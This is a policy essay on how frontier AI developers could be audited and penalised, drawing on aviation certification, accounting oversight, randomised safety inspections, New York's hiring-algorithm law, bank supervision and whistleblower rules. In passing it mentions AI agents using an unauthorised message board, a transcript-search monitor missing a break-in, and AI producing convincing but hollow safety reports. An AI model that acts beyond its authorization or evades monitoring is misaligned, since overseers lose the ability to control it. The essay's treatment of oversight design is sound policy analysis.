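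By late 2016 these employees were responsible for 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX. Boeing had first said that the flight-control software later involved in the two crashes could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees, and only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and extended the software to low speeds, but several FAA specialists did not learn of the change. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training airline pilots would need.

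Pressure inside the company made the problem worse. Boeing decided the pay and promotion of the employees delegated to judge, on the public's behalf, whether it had met the rules. In a Boeing survey that congressional investigators published, 39 per cent of the delegated employees who answered reported potential undue pressure.

An international panel of aviation authorities that reviewed the certification in 2019 concluded that the FAA knew too little about the software, and took too little part in the work, to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The panel did not blame delegation itself. An FAA engineer who had worked through the safety analysis might have asked why the software relied on a single sensor. A supervisor can notice that nobody has asked such a question only after doing enough similar work to know what the answer should look like.

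Congress tightened the rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer's delegated employees individually and give them an adviser at the agency. Manufacturers face fines for interfering with these employees' work. The FAA must also check the assumptions behind a critical new design feature before delegating decisions about that feature.

The reform dealt mainly with design, but the next failure was in manufacturing. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. The FAA sent inspectors into the plants for six weeks. *The New York Times* reported that Boeing failed 33 of 89 production checks and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems failed 7 of 13. Michael Whitaker, the head of the FAA, told senators that the agency's approach had been "too hands off", with too much auditing of paperwork and too little inspection.

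The FAA has since kept more inspectors at the factories and capped Boeing's production of the 737 MAX, though it raised the cap from 38 to 42 aircraft a month in October 2025. In 2025 it also renewed Boeing's delegation for three years. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue final airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing them, in alternate weeks with the FAA. Alternating keeps FAA inspectors in practice and gives them recent decisions of their own to compare with Boeing's.

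Like Boeing's delegated employees, the internal teams that the White House accord requires will know the systems well and depend on their employer for their careers. But no public body will approve them or protect them from interference. A government that wanted to rely on such teams would first need its own staff who could run the same tests. Those staff would have to keep testing new models, because knowledge of AI models goes out of date much faster than knowledge of airframes.

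### When governments do the checking themselves

Governments leave some checks to private firms and do others themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) looks for a pattern in this split across nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in fields such as aircraft, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. It divides each audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging that evidence.

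Public bodies did more of this work when the auditor would see sensitive information, checking was expensive, the risks were poorly understood, and a failure could badly hurt outsiders. They also did more in industries with a few large companies. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in all three steps. For radio devices, private firms collect and judge the evidence, and the government judges only those firms.

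Stein and colleagues turn this into a procedure for AI. A government first rates each check against the four conditions. If the conditions are strong, it uses its own staff or auditors it appoints. If they are weak, it assigns the check to whoever already has the people, skills and access, or can acquire them most cheaply. Finally, it matches particular auditors to particular checks.

A test of whether a frontier model could help make a biological weapon meets all four conditions, especially if the testers can examine or retrain the model. The testers would learn the developer's secrets and possibly the dangerous instructions, there is no agreed method for deciding when to stop, and a mistake would harm strangers. Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in such tests. They would have private firms, under public oversight, do most reviews of management and security, as well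 as tests that need only ordinary access to the model. Checking that a company held the meetings its framework promised, for example, is much like work auditors already do elsewhere.

They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this, as nuclear safety and the life sciences do, though they call the figure a rough first approximation. Their study describes who does the checking but doesn't measure whether it works. In aviation, their example of heavy public involvement, 45 officials supervised 1,500 Boeing employees. The four conditions are a good guide to where private checking is risky, but a government that takes over a check can still do it badly.

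### Who could audit AI developers today

Several kinds of organisation already examine frontier AI, though METR has avoided calling its own work auditing.

| Organisation | What it is | Where its money comes from | What it needs from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit research group | Donors | Invitations, internal data and free use of models |
| Gray Swan | Security startup | Investors and customers, including developers | Contracts |
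| Schellman | Assessment firm | The companies it assesses | Contracts |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | Taxpayers | Voluntary access to unreleased models |
| EU AI Office | Regulator | The EU budget | Little, because the law lets it demand documents and access |

Only the last of these can insist on seeing what it wants. Brundage and colleagues write that the public rarely sees the terms on which developers give outsiders access, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. METR is funded by donations, so it doesn't need to please a paying client, but it still has to stay on good terms with developers to keep its access, as its researchers acknowledged in their report on the Hugging Face attack.

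There are also too few people to do the checking. METR's assessment of how fast AI was speeding up research at Anthropic covered a single question and took about two and a half people 11 weeks, or roughly 27 person-weeks. If a full audit had 20 questions of that size, auditing the accord's six signatories once a year would take about 3,300 person-weeks, or more than 70 people working full time. Big accounting firms could supply enough people, but most of their staff have never tested a language model.

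Desai, who runs Schellman, says technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have skills the other group lacks. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers work, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, controls and evidence. She points to a joint service from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. The service combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests that AIUC repeats every quarter. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that auditors form consortia when no single organisation has all the skills.

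### Private auditors with a public overseer

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, because they doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise, staff and agility. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This nonprofit would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to use standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also want people to wait before moving between auditing and industry, and they call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

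Many of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that could win business or influence from it, including METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and AIUC, though they did not write on their employers' behalf. Their argument about expertise is still sound, because an American civil servant on the general pay scale earns less than $200,000 a year and AI developers pay experienced researchers several times that.

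An overseer's main threat is to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and that threat is weaker when there are few auditors. If only three groups can examine a frontier model, disqualifying one removes a third of the supply, and regulators would hesitate to do that, as they do with the Big Four accounting firms. A long waiting period between working for a developer and auditing one would also exclude many of the people who now know how to do the work, because they learned it at the developers.

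State inspectors avoid the worst conflicts of interest because they have no clients to lose and developers can't replace them with someone friendlier. They can also handle classified information about weapons and have legal powers that a contract can't give. But inspectors can become too close to an industry, and a change of government can weaken their agency. The PCAOB had its own source of income and members with fixed terms, yet the SEC could still cut its budget and replace most of its board. An AI overseer controlled by one political appointee would be just as vulnerable to political change.

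The PCAOB has one protection worth copying. By law, it must publish a report on every inspection of a firm that audits listed companies, a requirement Kramer says is unique among American regulators with inspection powers. With these reports, an outsider could compare the Big Four's results over several years and ask publicly why they had improved so suddenly.

The two models can also work together. Private auditors could carry out most reviews, while a public body assigned the auditors, paid them from a levy and repeated a random sample of their work. The public body's own staff could run the most sensitive model tests, which would keep them skilled enough to notice a poor private audit. Congress has begun to consider the subject in a House discussion draft from June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which has a subtitle on transparency, "Independent Verification"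 and whistleblower protection.

### The undefined auditor in the White House accord

The accord has no such overseer. Desai objects that it calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A firm might help design a developer's safety controls, agree to examine only those controls, and then approve them. Customers could mistake the approval for a judgement on the whole system.

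She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and an independent check on the quality of their work. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so a rule that favoured accredited assessors would send business to firms like hers and away from research groups like METR. *Fortune* disclosed this commercial interest above her article. The gap she describes is still real, because the phrase "auditor or evaluator" sets no standard. Her remedy needs more caution, because accreditation shows that a firm follows a recognised process, and no recognised process yet exists for deciding whether a frontier model is safe.

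The companies may end up defining for themselves who can audit them. Mascellino reports that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety, and those standards could cover auditors.

In the meantime, the accord's signatories could borrow a modest rule from finance. When an American listed company changes its auditor, it must announce the change within four business days, say whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and describe any serious disagreements from the previous two years. The former auditor then states in a letter whether it agrees with the company's account. Under this rule, a developer could still dismiss an auditor that had found something embarrassing, but it would have to disclose the dismissal and any serious disagreements publicly.

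## How often to inspect and how to punish

A developer that has to explain publicly why it dismissed an auditor suffers some embarrassment, but that may cost it less than following the rule. Economists describe the choice with a condition that Gary Becker made famous in 1968. Breaking a rule doesn't pay if

p × F > g

Here p is the chance that an authority detects the breach and punishes it, F is the penalty, and g is what the company gains from the breach.

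Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by skipping a set of tests, and the authorities punish 5 per cent of such breaches. To deter the developer, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion ($50 million ÷ 0.05). A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so a gain of that size is plausible. If better monitoring raised the chance of punishment to 50 per cent, a penalty just above $100 million would be enough.

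More frequent inspections raise p. Suppose a breach lasts 30 days and leaves no trace, and inspectors arrive on random days. The chance that at least one visit falls within those 30 days is 8 per cent with one visit a year, 29 per cent with four and 64 per cent with 12. But if the developer must keep logs it cannot alter, a single yearly visit could uncover the same breach months later. Good records can therefore replace many visits, although they don't stop a breach that is still going on.

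### The fines in AI law

The table applies the condition to a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, assuming a 5 per cent chance of punishment.

| Rule | Maximum fine | For this developer | Largest gain it would deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $50,000 |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million or $3 million | $50,000 or $150,000 |
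| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 per cent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million | $30 million |
| White House Accord | None | None | None |

Even the EU's maximum fine would deter the $50 million breach only if the chance of punishment rose above about 8 per cent. The state fines are far too small to deter it even if detection were certain. New York can also charge $1,000 a day for a missing or uncorrected disclosure statement, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein.

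Both states had considered larger fines. California's legislators cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. New York's maximums were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The vetoed SB 1047 would have capped fines at 10 per cent of a model's computing costs for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the two bills). For a model with $1 billion of computing costs, a first fine could have reached $100 million.

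The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* makes the fine depend on the severity of the violation and lets only the Attorney General sue, but it does not specify how to count violations. If a developer left the promised risk tiers out of three model reports, the state might count three violations and ask for $3 million, while the developer might argue that there was only one.

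Older laws can produce much larger penalties. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts sometimes count each misleading message separately. In 2020 a court counted about 275,000 violations in Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants and ordered the company to pay $1,250 for each, a total of $344 million. An appeals court later reduced the total to $302 million.

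California used that law against OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. The state served an investigative subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued on 15 November. The department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. California's general law on unfair competition may be a greater threat to OpenAI than its frontier AI law.

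### What the formula leaves out

A company can lose much more than the fine. Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in the two trading days after its emissions cheating became public. In 2008 the FDA barred more than 30 Ranbaxy drugs from the American market, nearly five years before the company agreed to pay $500 million. The European Commission can similarly require an AI developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. For a company with many European customers, that could cost more than a fine of 3 per cent of revenue.

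Courts can also hold a company responsible for harm even if it broke no specific rule. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards therefore already carry some legal weight. A court could also treat the White House accord's promises as evidence of what a careful developer does.

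The formula assumes that the company chose to break the rule. Knight Capital's technician left old code on the eighth server by mistake, so a larger fine could have helped only by persuading the firm to check installations more carefully. Companies also cannot pay more than they own. If an AI accident could cause damage worth several times a developer's assets, no fine would be large enough, and regulators would have to prevent the breach instead.

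Raising the fine, F, can also lower the probability of detection, p. A company facing a $2 billion fine has more reason to hide evidence than one facing a $1 billion fine, and its staff have more reason to keep quiet about near misses. If doubling the fine halved the chance of detection, deterrence would not improve.

### Two experiments with inspections

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety rules, oversees about 8 million workplaces. With its state partners, it can visit fewer than 1 per cent of them, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2024). At a detection rate of 1 per cent, a fine would have to be 100 times the gain from a violation to deter it. Employers rarely face fines of that size, so inspections should achieve little if deterrence depends only on the expected fine.

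Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which let researchers test the effect of inspections. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, 2012) presented the results to Congress. Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms that had not been inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected firms, and the cost of workers' compensation claims fell by 26 per cent. The improvement lasted at least five years, and the researchers detected no effect on jobs, sales or the firms' survival.

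The researchers counted compensation claims instead of using the firms' own injury logs, because inspectors often make firms keep better logs. When OSHA fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large factories reported more than doubled. An AI regulator should expect something similar, and a rise in reported incidents after its first inspections could be a sign of progress.

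A US Department of Labor review of the study rated its evidence as moderate. The inspecting agency had picked firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list it had picked them from, so they had to find matching firms themselves. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a later study of a federal programme that allocated some inspections at random, supports the result. It found that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 per cent.

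An experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat had a more disappointing result. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly, although the treatment more than doubled the number of inspections. The pollution control board's own staff carried out the inspections, and the board had to assign the extra ones at random. This experiment was separate from the state's trial of randomly assigned auditors. According to a summary with the same title by J-PAL, a network of economists, 481 factories received at least one inspection a year and about three on average, while 479 stayed under the usual system.

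Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak effect of the extra random inspections to poor targeting. When the board chose which factories to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. The board used its harshest penalties, such as closing a factory, mainly on extreme polluters, and the random inspections found fewer of them. The extra visits therefore did not much increase most factories' chance of serious punishment. In their simulation, inspections chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

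The Californian firms probably also learned more from their inspections. An employer may not know that a machine lacks a guard, and fixing it saves the employer money by preventing injuries. The firms in Levine's study each paid about $25,000 a year in workers' compensation, so a 26 per cent reduction saved them roughly $6,600 each. A factory owner in Gujarat often knows that the chimney is dirty, but has to pay for the cleaning equipment, while the neighbours breathe the smoke. However, the two studies differ in country, industry and method, so nobody can be sure how much each of these differences mattered.

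AI developers resemble both groups. A developer that learns of a security flaw will usually want to fix it, so an inspection can help even without a fine. But a developer is more like the factory owner when it knows that another month of testing would let a rival release first. Inspectors would get it to do that testing only if they could impose a serious penalty.

Targeting is easier in AI because so few companies build frontier models. A small agency could visit every one each year, then spend its remaining time where a breach would do the most harm. Johnson and colleagues found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing better which workplaces to inspect, and nearly as many by simply inspecting those where it expected the most injuries. An AI regulator should still choose a few inspections at random, to find problems it did not expect and to learn how common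 breaches are.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers software that helps decide whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such software must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that it uses the software.

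The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.7. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.7 complies if it publishes the figure.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They could not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it, and each employer decides whether its tool does. Two companies could use the same software to rank candidates, and only the one that gave the ranking more weight than any other factor would need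 an audit.

The study calls this situation "null compliance". An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, might have decided the law doesn't apply, or might have hidden a bad result. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. That could mean the tools are fair, or that employers with worse results did not publish them.

The fines do little to encourage publication. They run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year. Publishing a bad ratio could help rejected candidates win a discrimination case worth much more. Enforcement also depends on complaints, and candidates rarely know enough about an employer's software to complain.

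In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the findings. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the responsible department. That department had reviewed 32 employers' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department also did not use its enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

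On these figures, the city would have had roughly a 1.5 per cent chance of finding a real breach after a telephone complaint about it (0.25 × 1/17). Multiplying that by the maximum yearly fine gives an expected cost of about $8,000. This is a rough illustration, because the samples are small and the 17 problems were only potential ones, but the fines seem unlikely to have deterred anyone.

Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, even without enforcement. It is unknown whether this made hiring fairer, since the people who replaced the software may also be biased and their decisions do not have to be audited.

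The city's department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking them to demonstrate their tools. The department now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The paper also advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

Frontier AI laws are clearer about whom they cover, because they use thresholds for computing power and revenue. But outsiders cannot easily measure how much computing power a developer used, and they cannot tell whether a developer that reported no incidents had none or decided that none qualified. A regulator could require signed statements on both points. A developer near the threshold would declare that it was covered or explain why it was not, and every covered developer would report each quarter how many events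 it had considered reporting but decided did not qualify. The state can do little when a developer says nothing, but it could punish a false statement.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the problems nobody fixed

By the time Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's examiners had already found many of its weaknesses. The bank had roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. In November 2021 examiners issued six findings about how it would raise cash in a crisis, and in May 2022 they issued three more about its board, risk management and internal audit.

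Most of these findings were still open ten months later. In the summer of 2022, supervisors began preparing a formal agreement to make the bank fix its problems, but they had not finished it when the bank collapsed. Supervisory staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that in recent years they had felt they needed more evidence before acting. The bank's own model showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank badly. Managers changed the model's assumptions in 2022, which reduced the reported risk but not the actual risk.

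On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion when regulators closed the bank. In terms of the formula, examiners were likely to detect these problems, but the chance of a consequence was close to zero.

The Federal Reserve had handled Wells Fargo differently after that bank's staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In February 2018 it barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until its controls improved. The limit lasted until June 2025. The bank lost more business with each year of delay, so it had a continuing reason to fix its controls, which a one-time fine would not have given it.

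An AI regulator could attach a deadline and an automatic consequence to each serious finding. For example, a developer that had not fixed a monitoring gap within 90 days would have to stop adding internal agents until an inspector confirmed the fix. Under SB 53, by contrast, the state can only sue for a fine. Automatic limits would sometimes punish developers for findings that were wrong, so developers would need a quick way to appeal.

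### How much checking is worth paying for

Strict checking can waste money without catching more of the serious breaches. Drug companies used to send staff to hospitals to compare every entry in a trial's database with the patients' original records. In 2014 TransCelerate, an association of large drug companies, reported that this checking corrected about 1.1 per cent of the data. If each check takes 30 seconds, checking a million entries takes more than 8,000 hours and corrects about 11,000 of them, which is about 45 minutes per correction. Many of the corrections are too minor to affect the trial's result.

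TransCelerate's members had an interest in cutting these costs, but regulators had reached a similar view. In 2013 the FDA recommended risk-based monitoring, which means checking most closely where mistakes are most likely or would be most serious. A company might check every patient's consent, the primary endpoint and all serious side effects, but only a sample of routine measurements. It can also use statistics to look for odd patterns, such as a hospital whose patients all have nearly the same blood pressure.

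German researchers tested this approach in the ADAMON project, in which 11 clinical trials randomly assigned hospitals to risk-based or extensive monitoring. Auditors later found serious problems in similar shares of patients in both groups, although the extensive monitoring visits took more than twice as much time. Both shares were above half, so neither method worked especially well.

The auditors' fees would be a small expense for the largest AI developers. Auditing the accord's six signatories would take an estimated 3,300 person-weeks, as calculated earlier. At $10,000 a week, that would cost about $33 million, or $5.5 million each. This is about 0.03 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 1.1 per cent for one at SB 53's $500 million threshold. American finance law allows for differences in size by exempting small listed companies from an outside audit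 of their internal controls.

Delay is more expensive. If an audit held up a release by a week, the large developer could lose some of that week's sales, which might be worth far more than the audit. Auditors can reduce this cost by doing most of their work while the model is in development. They should spend most of their time on dangerous capabilities, security and agents that can take irreversible actions, and check only a sample of the rest.

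### Box-ticking and automated compliance

Critics of strict regimes worry that companies will learn to produce the right documents instead of making their products safer. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry, where serious safety problems persisted before the 2011 Fukushima disaster even though companies followed formal procedures. People in the industry tended to overlook what the researchers called "uncomfortable knowledge".

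Companies can also use a good audit result to distract from other problems. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that advertised 100 per cent accuracy for all demographic groups on a test method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The result had no bearing on how the company had collected people's photographs, for which it faced several lawsuits. Raji and colleagues also warn that vague standards turn audits into rubber stamps, as has happened with many audits of companies' environmental and social records.

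The Californian inspections show that box-ticking is avoidable, since compensation claims fell as well as rule violations. Inspectors of AI developers could also check results directly, by planting simulated breaches to see whether a developer's monitoring catches them. They could spend part of each visit without a checklist, following up anything that looks strange.

AI may make compliance cheaper. The legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier expect AI systems to take over many compliance tasks, and suggest that some AI rules take effect only once automation has cut the cost of compliance below a set level. This would protect small companies, but it would delay a rule until someone had measured that cost. The companies with the best cost data would also have a reason to exaggerate their costs.

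Banks provide some evidence that AI can lower the cost of monitoring. HSBC reported in 2023 that an AI system it developed with Google found two to four times as much suspicious activity as its old software and cut false alarms by 60 per cent. HSBC helped develop the system and Google sells it, so neither is a neutral source. If the figures are accurate, the drop in false alarms would free many analysts to work on real cases.

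Automated compliance still needs independent checks, as Anthropic learned when its transcript search missed a break-in. AI can also write a convincing safety report as easily as it can check one. If developers used it mainly to produce paperwork, compliance would cost less but become even more of a formality. Regulators should therefore automate the counting, comparing and searching first, and ask for fewer written descriptions.

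### Making executives sign

When a company is fined, the loss falls on its shareholders, who usually know nothing about the breach. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act addresses this by making a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer personally certify its quarterly and annual reports. They must state that they have evaluated the company's controls and that, to their knowledge, the report contains no important falsehood. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

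Prosecutors have found it hard to prove what an executive knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face charges under this part of the act. All five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to fraud, but a jury acquitted him in 2005. The duty probably works better at making executives ask questions. Many now require managers below them to sign similar statements about their own departments.

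Britain uses a lower standard of proof for senior bankers. A bank must give regulators a written list of each senior manager's responsibilities, and the regulators can penalise a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. In 2018 a failed computer upgrade locked many customers of the bank TSB out of their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, partly because he had relied on a supplier's assurances without checking them properly.

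AI law has only weak counterparts. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025 required developers to designate a senior employee responsible for compliance, according to CIO Dive, but Wiley Rein's summary of the final text does not list this duty. SB 53 bars developers from making false or misleading statements about their risks, though the California Legislature's analysis notes an exception for good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time.

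Executives at AI developers should certify specific facts, not that a model is safe, which nobody can yet know. A chief executive could certify that the company ran every test in its framework, that its monitor covered a stated share of agent sessions, and that the auditor received everything it asked for. The certificate should also list the checks the executive made before signing. An executive who signed without checking would then find it much harder to claim good faith.

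### Protecting and paying whistleblowers

Employees often know about a breach long before an inspector does, as Dinesh Thakur did at Ranbaxy. In a 2010 study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees had exposed about one in six, more than the SEC or the companies' auditors. But 82 per cent of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

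Rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, where employees can often claim a share of money recovered for the government, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Health care also differs from those industries in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. Since 2011 the SEC has run its own reward programme, which pays 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties in cases where they exceed $1 million. One person received $279 million in 2023.

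SB 53 protects some whistleblowers but doesn't pay them. It forbids retaliation and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, as the National Law Review explains. Anyone who uses the channel must receive a monthly update on the investigation, and developers must remind covered staff of their rights every year, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court to stop it and award legal fees, but Regulatory Oversight (2025) notes that the law offers no other remedy.

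Legislators also removed contractors from the bill's protections, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility further. The law mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed agents using an unauthorised message board might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of a rule, but much dangerous behaviour in AI development breaks no rule yet.

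A reward based on SB 53's fines would be too small to matter. Thirty per cent of $1 million is $300,000, less than many researchers at frontier developers earn in a year, and a whistleblower might never work in the industry again. Under the SEC's rules, a single $1 million fine would not qualify for a reward, because the total must exceed $1 million. A state could instead pay a fixed sum from the levy that funds its auditors, or raise the fines. Ten per cent of the EU's maximum fine for the developer in the table would be $60 million, enough to replace a career's earnings.

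Large rewards also attract weak or malicious claims, and may tempt staff to let a problem grow before they report it. The SEC limits both problems by paying only for original information that leads to a successful case, and by reducing the award if the whistleblower delayed unreasonably. It can also raise the award if the whistleblower reported the problem inside the company first.

Some AI researchers have spoken out without a reward, usually after leaving their jobs. *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (The Chief, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had also worked at OpenAI, told New York's City Council in October that the industry's approach was "extremely reckless". A warning that broad gives an inspector little to investigate. Current employees could supply dates, file names and the names of the people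 who approved a decision, if they had a secure way to reach a regulator. The EU's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for such reports in November 2025, and since August 2026 EU law has protected staff who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation.
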